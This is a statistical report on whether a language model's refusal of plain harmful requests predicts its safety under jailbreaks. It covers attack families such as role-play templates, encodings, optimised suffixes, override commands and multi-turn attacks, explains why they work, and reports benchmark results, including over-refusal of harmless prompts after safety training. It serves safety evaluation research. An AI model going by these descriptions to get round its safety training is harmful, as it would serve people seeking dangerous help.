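# Does refusing plain harmful requests predict how much a language model degrades under attack?

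## The question and the background it needs

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text one fragment at a time. Their developers train them to refuse requests for harmful help. Testers most often check this training by sending the model a list of harmful requests, worded as an ordinary user would word them, and counting how many it handles safely. Baseline safety is the share of these unmodified requests to which the model gives no violating answer.

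A jailbreak is user input designed to make a model give an answer that its safety training or filters should prevent. Attacked safety is the share of the same requests that the model still handles safely when they arrive through jailbreaks. The safety drop is baseline safety minus attacked safety, in percentage points. MLCommons, a non-profit consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, calls this drop the Resilience Gap. It gives the example of a model that falls from 80% to 60%, a gap of 20 points.

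Attacked safety takes much more work to measure than baseline safety. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) point out in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* that a full test often takes thousands of adversarial prompts, and that testers must repeat it for every new set of model weights and every new system prompt (the standing instructions a company places before each conversation). If baseline safety predicted attacked safety, testers could measure baseline safety instead.

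### How a chat model comes to refuse

Few developers publish their whole training recipe, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes one for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. It follows the usual order, starting with pretraining. In this stage the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across as many as 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and other text, and nothing in that objective rewards it for refusing a request.

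After pretraining, developers instruction-tune the model by training it to reproduce the assistant's side of example conversations, a method called supervised fine-tuning. To teach safety, they include examples in which the assistant refuses a harmful request. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model took 3.4 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the pretraining text. For the sister models that reason before answering, the source datasets held about 2.8 million examples after filtering. About 90,000 of these, or 3%, came from the three datasets concerned with safety and refusal.

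Preference training then refines the behaviour. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the developer supplies two answers to one prompt and marks which is better. Training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, measured against a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. For a harmful request, the better answer is a refusal and the worse one complies. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) reports the effect of each stage in Hausa. After supervised fine-tuning on the study's best data, the model refused fluently but also turned away 40.5% of harmless prompts. Adding DPO cut that to 11%, and the model still refused every harmful prompt.

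In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) gave the 7B Olmo 3 model further multilingual safety training. The share of their harmful requests that it answered unsafely fell from 21.5% to 4.3% after fine-tuning and to 2.9% after DPO. Its refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones rose from 2.7% to 28.4% after fine-tuning, then fell only to 19.8% after DPO. Some of the gain in safety may therefore come from a greater tendency to refuse anything that resembles a harmful request.

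Refusal training also works poorly when harmless and harmful requests resemble each other. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, by Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), describes it as teaching a model to answer or refuse according to the intent that the wording suggests. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a neutrally worded technical question about firing pyrotechnics but refused a more suspicious wording that asked for the same information. For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the reward used in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model produces answers and training strengthens those that score well. The new reward multiplied helpfulness by safety, each scored from 0 to 1, so a severely unsafe answer scored 0 however useful it was. In a controlled comparison, the old and new methods did about equally well on openly malicious requests, but the new one was safer on requests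 with both innocent and harmful uses. A test made up only of plainly harmful requests would have missed most of that difference.

### What a jailbreak exploits

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives two reasons why such attacks work on models that refuse the plain request, and most later work starts from these reasons.

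They called the first cause competing objectives. Training pushes a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt in which these aims conflict. The second is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of input than safety training does, so the model understands some inputs that it never learned to refuse. The token counts for Olmo 3 give an idea of how large the gap between pretraining and safety training can be.

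Attacks fall into families that exploit these weaknesses in different ways. Templates and role-play wrap the request in a ready-made text, often about a character with its own rules, and can work because the habit of following instructions competes with the habit of refusing. Encoding and translation put the request into a cipher, an altered spelling or a less common language, which the model can read but its safety examples seldom covered. Optimised suffixes are strings, often gibberish, that a search program attaches to the request. They can work because the search selects strings that make the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing, and a model that has begun this way is unlikely to refuse. Another language model can write the attack, rewording the request until it finds a version that the safety training missed. Multi-turn attacks spread the request over a conversation in which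 each message looks acceptable given the ones before it.

The families of attack require different resources. A template needs one message and no skill. Suffix searches usually need the model's internal weights, although NIST notes that suffixes found on an open model can transfer to a closed one. Many of the model-written and multi-turn attacks are adaptive, meaning that the attacker revises them to suit the particular model, so their success depends on the attack budget, which is the number of tries or the amount of computing or money the attacker may use.

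Wei and colleagues supported the first cause with paired trials on GPT-4. An attack that told the model to begin its answer with an agreeable phrase succeeded on 22% of 32 harmful requests, against 6% when the phrase was a neutral greeting. An attack that ruled out the usual refusal language succeeded on 25%, and on none when they inverted its rules. These are differences of only five and eight requests, so the percentages are rough, but both differences are in the direction the theory predicts. Combinations of attacks succeeded most often, reaching 94% on GPT-4. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) attributes such results to mismatched generalisation, since combining techniques that a model withstands individually may produce a prompt outside the range of its safety training.

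Their results across models bear directly on prediction. The table gives the percentage of the 32 requests that ended in an on-topic harmful answer.

| Model (2023) | Plain request | A popular role-play template | An encoding attack | Any of 28 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3 | 97 | 3 | 100 |
| GPT-4 | 3 | 75 | 34 | 100 |
| Claude v1.3 | 0 | 0 | 38 | 100 |

On plain requests, the models differed by one answer. Role-play separated them almost completely. Claude refused even a harmless control prompt under the role-play templates, which is evidence that Anthropic had trained it against harmful role-play in particular. GPT-3.5 ranked first under the encoding attack, but only because it could not decode the text; 91% of its replies were unclear. An attacker who could try every attack broke all three models on every request. The models are long obsolete, but the pattern in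 the table is the reason to doubt that a single score on plain requests can represent how a model does under all attacks.

Jailbreaks may have more than these two causes. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the two causes a prominent hypothesis and says the reasons for particular failures are not well enough understood. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) studied the internal activity of five small open models, using 35 attack methods on 300 harmful requests. The median attack succeeded 4% of the time on both Gemma 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, but the most damaging attack was different for each model. They then trained classifiers to predict from a model's internal activity whether a jailbreak would succeed. The classifiers were at least 70% accurate on the attacks used in training, but often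 did worse than chance on an attack left out of training. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that all jailbreaks exploit the same internal weakness.

### The standard experiment

Nearly every study runs the same experiment. The tester starts with a set of seed requests that a safe model should not fulfil and sends them unchanged to get the baseline. An attack then transforms each seed into one or more jailbreak prompts, the model answers, and a judge, either a person or another model, decides whether the answer is violating. In the notation of *SoK*, a survey of the field (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a transformation *T* turns the harmful request *P* into *T*(*P*), the model *M* returns the response *R* = *M*(*T*(*P*)), and the attack succeeds if Judge(*R*, *P*) is true. The judge compares the answer with the original request *P* because the disguised version may no longer show what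 the attacker wanted.

Studies define attack success rate (ASR) in two ways. Some report the share of attempts that succeed. Others report the share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeds, as in the last column of the table above. This second rate can rise but not fall as the attacker tries more prompts, and Neuwinger and colleagues warn against reading that rise as a sign that each attempt has become more effective. Direct ASR is the success rate with no attack applied, so it equals 100% minus baseline safety.

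Judges also vary. Wei and colleagues labelled every answer by hand and kept a separate category for unclear ones. The simplest automatic judge looks for stock refusal phrases and counts any other reply of reasonable length as a success, so it can count a confused answer as a jailbreak. Helm and colleagues scored 79 models with both this type of judge and a language model. The two sets of ASRs had a rank correlation of 0.87, on a scale from -1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order). The two judges therefore agreed closely on which models are weak, though not necessarily on how weak they are. Model judges also make mistakes. MLCommons puts its judge's false-safe rate at 17.1% and its false-unsafe rate at 29.7%.

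ASR is also an incomplete measure of an attack. Xu and colleagues observe that an attack with a high ASR may not give the same result from one run to the next, and that two attacks with similar ASRs may exploit quite different weaknesses.

### Three questions that look like one

Whether baseline safety "predicts" behaviour under attack can mean three things. The first is whether it predicts the order of the models, so that the model with the best baseline score is also the safest under attack. The second is whether it predicts attacked safety itself, so that a tester who knows a model's baseline score can estimate its attacked score to within a few points. The third is whether it predicts the size of the drop between the two scores.

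The table uses three invented models to show how the answers can differ. Each model is tested on three attack sets. An attack set is the collection of jailbreaks a study uses, together with their weights and the number of tries. Each cell gives the model's safety under attack as a percentage, with the drop in brackets.

| Model | Baseline safety | Attack set 1 | Attack set 2 | Attack set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
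| A | 98 | 78 (20) | 90 (8) | 40 (58) |
| B | 94 | 74 (20) | 50 (44) | 70 (24) |
| C | 88 | 68 (20) | 48 (40) | 75 (13) |

Under set 1, every model loses 20 points. Baseline safety predicts both the order of the models and their exact safety under attack, but it can't predict which model falls furthest because they all fall equally. Under set 2, baseline safety still predicts the order but not the attacked scores, because the 4-point gap between A and B grows to 40 points and the 6-point gap between B and C shrinks to 2. Set 3 reverses the order, so a buyer who chose A for its 98% baseline now has the weakest of the three models. Yet baseline safety predicts the ranking of the drops perfectly, since models with higher baselines always fall further. Only the attacks differ between columns, so a drop measured with one attack set is not automatically a property of the model.

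Neuwinger and colleagues sent eight open models 200 harmful requests in plain English, and three of the models gave no unsafe answers. The researchers also translated the requests into other languages, adapted them to local circumstances and put them inside jailbreak wrappers. With all three changes, the attack success r(ASR) for the models that had scored zero was 0.2% for GPT-OSS-20B, 16.6% for Olmo 3.1 32B and 24.6% for Apertus v1.5 8B. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest ASR in plain English, 13%, but its ASR under attack was 10.3%. Across all eight models, the published figures give a rank correlation of about 0.3 between direct and attacked ASR, which is too low to distinguish from zero with so few models. Because the three changes were made together, we can't tell from this comparison how much each one mattered, but translation alone raised Olmo's ASR from 0% to 13.7% and lowered Llama's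 from 13% to 5.3%. The plain-English scores are also uncertain, since zero unsafe answers to 200 requests is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%.

Which of the three questions matters depends on who is asking. A company choosing between two models needs to know their order under attack. A regulator setting a minimum standard needs to know the level of attacked safety, and a developer deciding whether to pay for hardening a model needs to know the drop. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists purchasers, consumers, standards bodies and policymakers among those its safety benchmark should inform. They can look up baseline grades for the systems tested in English and French, but not attacked safety, because MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, still a draft release, withholds the models' names. Anyone who uses the public grades to judge how well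 a model will withstand misuse is assuming an answer to at least one of the three questions.

There may be other shortcuts besides baseline safety. The networking company Cisco (2026) argues that widely used safety benchmarks understate the risk from repeated attempts because they test single messages. It suggests that organisations publish ASR for each attack family with every model release. To reduce the testing needed, Helm and colleagues propose sending a new model a few attack prompts and comparing its answers with those of models already tested. With 50 prompts instead of 2,622, their method identified the most susceptible quarter of models with a score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect and guessing would give about 0.25.

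## How to measure the drop and attribute it to model or attack

### Three measures of the same fall

Researchers usually measure the drop by subtracting a model's safety under attack from its baseline safety, though other measures exist. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) used subtraction in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, sending 264 harmful requests to eight open models, first as written and then using eleven jailbreaks. On average, the share of violating answers rose 7.57 points, from 11.08% to 18.65%.

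A tester can also divide the violating rate under attack by the baseline violating rate, or compare the odds. If a share *p* of answers is violating, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The table applies the three measures to two invented models and to the MLCommons average.

| | Violating at baseline | Violating under attack | Difference (points) | Ratio | Change in log-odds |
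|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model D | 1% | 21% | 20 | 21 | 3.27 |
| Model E | 20% | 40% | 20 | 2 | 0.98 |
| MLCommons v1.0 average | 11.08% | 18.65% | 7.57 | 1.68 | 0.61 |

Percentage points are useful for estimating how many extra harmful answers to expect from 100 jailbreak attempts, and by that measure D and E are equal. The ratio shows that D had almost no violations to begin with, but one answer can change it a lot. In a test of 100 requests, D's 1% is a single harmful answer. A second would halve the ratio to 10.5, and with none the ratio would be undefined. Log-odds are also undefined at zero, and a common fix is to add 0.5 to each count.

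Whether some models degrade more than others depends partly on the scale used to measure the drop. Log-odds fit the idea that an attack multiplies every model's odds of failing by the same factor. If that factor is 10, a model with a 1% violation rate goes to 9%, one at 20% goes to 71%, and one at 80% goes to 98%. These drops in safety are about 8, 51 and 18 percentage points, but all three are the same size in log-odds.

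### Why baseline and drop correlate by construction

Baseline safety can correlate with the drop across models simply because the drop is baseline safety minus attacked safety. Suppose four models cover every combination of 70% or 90% baseline safety with 70% or 90% attacked safety. Among these models, baseline safety doesn't predict attacked safety. But the two models with 90% baselines have drops of 0 and 20 points, and the two with 70% baselines have drops of −20 and 0, so the correlation between baseline and drop is 0.71.

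Medical statisticians call this mathematical coupling, and they have argued about it for decades because trials often relate patients' improvement to their starting point. Clifton and Clifton (2019), in *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score*, showed that the correlation between baseline and change is usually negative when the change is the later score minus the baseline. The drop is the baseline minus the later score, so its correlation with the baseline is usually positive.

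Goldsmith, Kitago and colleagues (2022), in *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule*, set out the formula in a study of recovery after stroke. With the sign changed to fit the drop, it is:

*r* = (1 − *ρ*√*k*) / √(1 + *k* − 2*ρ*√*k*)

Here *r* is the correlation between baseline safety and the drop, *ρ* is the correlation between baseline and attacked safety, and *k* is the variance of attacked safety divided by the variance of baseline safety. If the two scores are uncorrelated (*ρ* = 0) and have equal variance (*k* = 1), *r* is 1/√2, or about 0.71, so zero is the wrong null value for testing *r* in such data.

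Jailbreak tests can be far from equal spread in either direction. When baseline scores cluster near 100% and attacked scores vary widely, *k* is large. With *k* = 16 and no relation between the scores, *r* is only 0.24. If *ρ* then rises to 0.5, *r* becomes −0.28, so models with better baselines tend to fall less. An attack strong enough to bring every model down to about the same level makes *k* small. One of the simulated datasets that Goldsmith and colleagues used has *ρ* = 0 and *k* = 0.16, which gives a correlation of 0.93. The baseline then predicts the drop almost perfectly but doesn't predict attacked safety at all. They argue that such a pattern is a real finding, because something must have narrowed the spread, but it would not help a buyer choose between models.

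Plotting the drop against baseline safety adds no evidence beyond a plot of attacked safety against baseline safety. *Proportional Recovery After Stroke* points out that regressing the change on the baseline is equivalent to regressing the outcome on the baseline. If attacked safety rises by *b* points for each extra point of baseline safety, the drop rises by 1 − *b* points. Models with better baselines therefore fall further when *b* is below 1 and less when *b* is above 1.

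Measurement error adds to the problem, because if a model happens to refuse more plain requests than it normally would, its baseline and its drop both come out too high. *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* describes trials in which blood-pressure drugs seemed to work best in patients with the highest initial pressure, an association that disappeared under more suitable analysis. With 50 requests, a model whose true baseline is 96% has a standard error of almost 3 points, which is as large as many differences between models. A tester can remove this particular error by using one batch of plain requests to predict the drop and a separate batch to calculate it.

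The statistician Oldham proposed correlating the change with the average of the two scores. This correlation is zero whenever the two scores have equal spreads. Goldsmith and colleagues prefer to report *k* and *ρ* together and then compare how well rival models predict held-out data. They acknowledge that Oldham's method does not deal with ceiling effects.

Safety scores run from 0% to 100%, so a model's baseline limits how far its score can move. A model that starts at 54% can lose at most 54 points, while one that starts at 100% can lose 100 but cannot improve. Three of the eight models in the MLCommons benchmark had negative gaps, meaning they had fewer violations under attack than at baseline. Maple and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including that a model may refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak. If these models had already refused every request at baseline, the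 same behaviour would have produced a gap of zero. The benchmark kept such requests to a minimum by including only those that at least two of twelve screening models had answered unsafely. This lets scores move in either direction, but it also means that the 11% baseline is a result of how the requests were selected.

### Splitting a table into model, attack and interaction

Suppose a study reports the attack success rate (ASR) of several models under several attacks, with one row for each model and one column for each attack. A model's effect is its row average minus the overall average, and an attack's effect is its column average minus the overall average. Adding both effects to the overall average gives the ASR each cell would have if each attack changed every model's ASR by the same amount. The cell's actual ASR minus this value is the model-by-attack interaction. Squaring the model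 effects, attack effects and interactions, summing each over all cells, and dividing each sum by the total of the three gives their shares of the variance.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models as raters, explains how to read such shares. Main effects move all the scores up or down together, while interactions indicate how much the order changes. For jailbreaks, a large attack share means that the level of safety under attack depends heavily on the attack set, even if the order of the models does not. Only the interaction can change the models' order from one attack to another, but it may also change just the gaps between their scores.

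*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) tested seven open models with 50 direct requests and 50 prompts from each of four attack families: role-play, hypothetical framing, commands meant to override the safety rules, and obfuscated text. A language model judged the answers and counted fully and partly harmful ones as successes. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the paper's published rates.

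| Model | Direct ASR (%) | Role-play | Hypothetical | Override | Obfuscation | Mean of four attacks | Mean drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 46 | 62 | 94 | 36 | 72 | 66.0 | 20.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4 | 2 | 82 | 6 | 60 | 37.5 | 33.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | 6 | 66 | 8 | 62 | 35.5 | 31.5 |
| Gemma2-9B | 0 | 14 | 56 | 4 | 56 | 32.5 | 32.5 |
| Phi-4-14B | 0 | 6 | 32 | 0 | 62 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
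| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 6 | 26 | 0 | 60 | 23.0 | 23.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0 | 2 | 18 | 2 | 64 | 21.5 | 21.5 |

The 28 attacked cells average 34.4%. Llama-3-8B's average is 12.9 points lower and hypothetical framing's is 19.0 points higher, so without an interaction the model's rate under hypothetical framing would be 40.5%. The actual rate was 18%, which leaves an interaction of −22.5 points. Repeating this for every cell gives the first row of the next table. The other rows give the results for different measures, models or attacks.

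| What the split covers | Attack share (%) | Model share (%) | Interaction share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, all seven models, four families | 64 | 23 | 14 |
| Drop from the direct rate, same cells | 79 | 4 | 17 |
| ASR without Mistral-7B | 82 | 5 | 13 |
| ASR, hypothetical framing and obfuscation only | 5 | 53 | 42 |

Subtracting a model's direct rate lowers all four of its cells by the same amount, so it changes the model averages but not the differences between attacks or the interaction. The sum of squares for models falls from 5,591 to 766. The other two shares in the second row grow only because the total has shrunk, so they don't prove that the drop is due to the attack. The subtraction shows that most of the difference between models under attack was already present in the direct requests.

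Nearly all of that difference came from Mistral-7B. It gave harmful answers to 46% of direct requests and was the least safe model under every attack family, yet it had the smallest drop. Its safety was already low without an attack, so it had less room to fall. Ranking these models by drop alone would therefore put the least safe one first. Mistral-7B's change in log-odds is also the smallest, at 0.82 compared with 2.67 for Llama-3.2-3B.

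Across the seven models, direct ASR and mean attacked ASR have a rank correlation of 0.90, though four models tie at zero on direct requests. Baseline safety and the drop have a rank correlation of only 0.06. Their Pearson correlation is 0.46 with Mistral-7B included and −0.69 without it, so whether better baselines appear to go with larger or smaller drops depends on that one model.

The attack share depends heavily on which attacks are included. Role-play and override averaged 14% and 8%, against 53% and 62% for the other two families, and this difference produces most of the attack share. With only the two effective families, shown in the last row of the table, the attack share falls to 5% and the interaction rises to 42%. All these shares are specific to the attacks and models tested, so other studies may find different ones.

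With 50 prompts per cell, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points, so the 1.5-point difference between the drops of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B is too small to distinguish from random error. Such error would account for only about 2 of the interaction's 14 percentage points. But each family had its own prompts, so a "drop" here compares different requests as well as different wrappings. The MLCommons design avoids this by using the same requests for the baseline and the attack.

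An average can also hide an interaction. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six leading models on safety benchmarks without jailbreaks, comparing direct use with three kinds of surrounding software. The type of software explained only 0.5% of the variation in outcomes. But on one set of questions about flattery, software that split each task into parts lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

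### How the judge changes the answer

Niloy and Rahaman also scored their answers with a rule-based judge that looked for stock refusal phrases. By attack success rate, Llama-3.1-8B was the most vulnerable of the seven models under this judge, at 40.8%, but close to the safest under the language-model judge, at 18.4%. The rates for Llama-3-8B, the previous release, were 16.8% and 17.2%. The rule-based judge missed refusals typed with curly apostrophes, which accounted for at least 49 of the 102 "successes" it counted against Llama-3.1-8B. Removing those 49 lowers the model's rate to 21.2%.

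The choice of judge also affects the drop. For Mistral-7B, the rule-based judge gave a direct rate of 16%, compared with 46% from the language-model judge, and the published totals imply a drop of 29.5 points instead of 20. The language-model judge is not a firm reference either. Niloy and Rahaman have not validated it against human labels, it read only the first 500 characters of each answer, and it is Phi-4-14B, one of the models under test. It rated only 2.6% of all answers as fully harmful and 29.1% as at least partly harmful, and a preliminary check by a non-expert found much lower rates of harm.

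Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for how a judge's errors distort an ASR. If the true rate is *α*, the measured rate is on average TPR × *α* + FPR × (1 − *α*), where TPR is the share of violating answers the judge flags and FPR is the share of harmless answers it flags. In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured rates are 60% and 46%. These figures imply that the judge flags 90% of violating answers and 30% of harmless ones from the first system, compared with 76% and 16% from the second.

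A judge with the same error rates on plain and jailbroken answers therefore multiplies the true drop by TPR − FPR. In the example this is 0.6 for both systems, so a true drop of 20 points would appear as 12. If the error rates differ between the two conditions, the judge can show a drop where none exists. A judge that wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers to plain requests and 30% of harmless answers to jailbreaks would show a 25-point drop for a model that never gave a violating answer.

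*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives evidence that judge errors do vary in this way. It compared automatic judges with more than 6,000 human labels across four models and several attacks. On direct requests, one widely used judge was 45% accurate for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% accurate for a larger Gemma model. These figures understate the judge's overall accuracy, because the human labellers saw only answers that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. In a table of ASRs, errors that depend on the pairing of model and attack look the same as a real interaction between the two.

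*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) found much better agreement with human labels, and large differences between judges. Of 330 answers that were not outright refusals, people counted 73 as successful jailbreaks. The published scores imply that the JailbreakBench judge flagged about 85, 30 of them wrongly, while the best judge, JADES, flagged about 77, 10 of them wrongly. Both totals are fairly close to 73 because missed jailbreaks offset false alarms, but they might not offset each other for each model separately.

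The judge can even decide whether a study attributes its results to models or to attacks. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three small open models, using 50 requests, and scored the outcomes in three ways. They did not split the variance, but their published rates allow it:

| Judge | Mean ASR (%) | Attack share (%) | Model share (%) | Interaction share (%) |
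|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching of refusal phrases | 68 | 55 | 29 | 16 |
| Classifier trained on human preferences | 20 | 83 | 5 | 12 |
| Qwen3 with a published scoring guide | 27 | 33 | 38 | 30 |

The choice of model matters more than the choice of attack when the Qwen3 judge scores the answers, but hardly matters when the classifier does. Three models are too few for stable shares, and the judges chose differently among several answers to a request, but the contrast is too large to ignore. Much of it comes from attacks that translate the request into a less common language, which succeeded 96.0% of the time by phrase matching and 2.7% by the Qwen3 judge. When Nguyen and colleagues read 50 answers from one model, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

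### Why rates from different papers cannot be compared

Two papers can use the same judge and still measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a comparison in which one attack scored 89% with 392 attempts per request and another scored 31% with one. The requests may also be poor tests. In one set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts, models answered between 31% and 52% without a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten prompts on political activities against OpenAI's policy and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two that were plainly allowed. A model that answers such prompts gets a low baseline score without having done anything unsafe, so its measured drop will be too small.

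An attack's strength also depends on its settings. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) tested 36 settings of an attack that teaches the model a cipher. The best setting succeeded on 81% of requests against Mistral-7B and 17% against Llama-3.1-8B, while the average setting succeeded on 16% and 3%. The gap between the two models is therefore 64 points if a paper reports the best setting and 13 points if it reports the average. The order of models can also change with the attack. The best cipher setting succeeded more often against Mistral-7B (81%) than against Qwen3-0.6B (52%), but the best setting of an attack that another language model writes and refines succeeded slightly less often against Mistral-7B (69%) than against Qwen3-0.6B (75%).

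When MLCommons built its benchmark, it could not always reproduce the attack success rates in the original publications, even after trying a range of documented settings and keeping the most effective. Maple, Yucel and colleagues attribute this to different definitions of success, different judges, newer target models, and attacks tuned to one model that transfer poorly to others. A baseline from one paper and an attacked score from another can differ in all these ways, so subtracting one from the other does not give a safety drop.

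## MLCommons: 39 open models tested with and without jailbreaks

MLCommons avoided these mismatches by collecting both scores itself. For version 0.5 of its AILuminate Jailbreak benchmark, a draft from October 2025, it sent the same requests with and without jailbreaks to 39 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. One judge assessed all the answers. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) reports that average safety fell from 79.89% without jailbreaks to 60.07% with them, and that every model scored lower under attack.

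### How the benchmark works

The test uses 1,200 English requests from the public practice set of MLCommons' safety benchmark. They cover 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime, privacy and unsafe medical or legal advice. Some are written as if by a naive user and others as if by a user with technical knowledge. Because the practice set is public, developers could have trained their models on these requests, which would raise the baseline without necessarily helping against jailbreaks.

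Goel and colleagues sent each request unchanged, then rewrote it with each of their jailbreak methods, which they call "tactics". All the tactics came from published work and fell into two broad families, templates and encodings. The benchmark left out attacks that search for an optimised suffix. MLCommons keeps the tactics secret, but their numbering runs to at least 19, which would mean at least 22,800 attack prompts for each model.

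Each model received one prompt per tactic for each request, and all tactics counted equally, so attacked safety is an average over tactics. Goel and colleagues say it does not measure risk, because an attacker who can try many prompts needs only one to work.

The models came from the 100 highest-ranked open-weight models on LMSys Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, as of 28 August 2025. To test as many as possible, MLCommons started with those that were easiest to run and skipped any that failed, so the 39 are a convenience sample. They are also now more than a year old. MLCommons doesn't name models in unfinished benchmarks, so outsiders can't check whether the drop varies with a model's size, developer or training method.

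MLCommons also converts each score to a grade by comparing the model's share of violating answers with that of a reference model. A model earns Very Good if it has fewer than half as many violations as the reference, Good if it has up to 1.5 times as many, Fair if it has up to three times as many, and Poor above that. Excellent requires a violation rate of 0.1% or less. On its results page, MLCommons sets the limits between the four lower grades at violation rates of 7.7%, 23.1% and 46.3%, which implies a rate of about 15.4% for the reference model. The same limits apply to both the baseline and jailbreak grades.

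### Baseline grades and the order under attack

Jailbreaks raised the share of violating answers from 20.1% to 39.9%, an average Resilience Gap of 19.81 points. Of the 39 models, 29 fell by one grade, six fell by two and four kept their grade. None was graded above Good under attack.

These counts allow a rough test of whether baseline grades predict which models do best under attack. Three models had a baseline grade of Very Good. One of them fell to Fair under attack, so the other two must have fallen to Good, the highest jailbreak grade any model got. At most four of the other 36 models also got Good, because no model improved, so they must have started at Good and stayed there, and only four models kept their grade. If baseline grades were unrelated to jailbreak grades, the top three would do this well no more than about 6% of the time. This is weak evidence that the best models on plain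 requests also tend to do best under attack.

In this test, a good baseline was necessary but not sufficient for a good jailbreak grade. No model with a Fair or Poor baseline was graded Good under attack, and five models fell from Good to Poor, the largest group among those that fell two grades.

Goel and colleagues nevertheless treated safety and jailbreak resistance as "independent characteristics of an AI system". They reasoned that people often consider resistance to attacks separately from a model's core alignment, and that a system can be strong in one without being strong in the other. This was a decision about how to grade models, not a finding that the two scores are uncorrelated, and the grades suggest some relationship between them.

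### What "one grade lower" can mean

Most of the models fell by exactly one grade, but the grades are too coarse to show that jailbreaks weakened them all by about the same amount. The table shows the range of score drops possible for each change of grade, given that every model's score fell.

| Baseline grade and jailbreak grade | Smallest possible drop (points) | Largest possible drop (points) |
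|---|---|---|
| Very Good to Good | just above 0 | 23.0 |
| Good to Fair | just above 0 | 38.6 |
| Fair to Poor | just above 0 | 76.9 |
| Very Good to Fair | 15.4 | 46.2 |
| Good to Poor | 23.2 | 92.3 |
| Good to Good | just above 0 | 15.4 |
| Fair to Fair | just above 0 | 23.2 |
| Poor to Poor | just above 0 | 53.7 |

A model loses one grade if its violation rate rises 0.2 points, from 23.0% to 23.2%, and also if it rises 38.4 points, from 7.8% to 46.2%. A model can keep its Fair grade even though its violation rate rises more than that of a model that falls from Very Good to Fair.

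One-grade falls are also common because the average drop, 19.8 points, is about as large as a grade band. The Good band is 15.4 points wide and the Fair band is 23.2. If every model lost 19.8 points, every Good model would become Fair and most Fair models would become Poor. Nearly the same thing would happen if every model's odds of giving a violating answer were multiplied by 2.6, the factor implied by the two averages. So we can't tell from the number of one-grade falls whether models lose the same number of points, have their odds multiplied by the same factor, or neither.

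The drops can't all have been the same size, because the five models that fell from Good to Poor each lost at least 23.2 points, more than the average. But the differences could be small or large. The published counts would fit if those five models had each lost about 23.3 points and the other 34 about 19.3. They would also fit if some models that fell one grade had lost less than one point and others more than 38.

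### Hazards

The drop was similar for most types of harmful request. The table below lists the hazards in order of baseline safety, averaged over all 39 models.

| Hazard | Baseline safety (%) | Attacked safety (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 88.9 | 63.2 | 25.7 |
| Intellectual property | 88.1 | 65.9 | 22.3 |
| Privacy | 85.2 | 63.8 | 21.3 |
| Specialised advice | 84.9 | 64.6 | 20.3 |
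| Non-violent crimes | 82.3 | 60.0 | 22.3 |
| Sex-related crimes | 81.9 | 61.9 | 20.0 |
| Defamation | 81.8 | 58.5 | 23.3 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 79.9 | 56.4 | 23.5 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 77.3 | 59.2 | 18.2 |
| Violent crimes | 75.2 | 55.9 | 19.3 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 73.9 | 58.7 | 15.3 |
| Sexual content | 59.3 | 52.9 | 6.4 |

For 11 of the 12 hazards, the drop was within 6 points of the average. Goel and colleagues conclude that no single hazard or small group of hazards was responsible for the overall drop.

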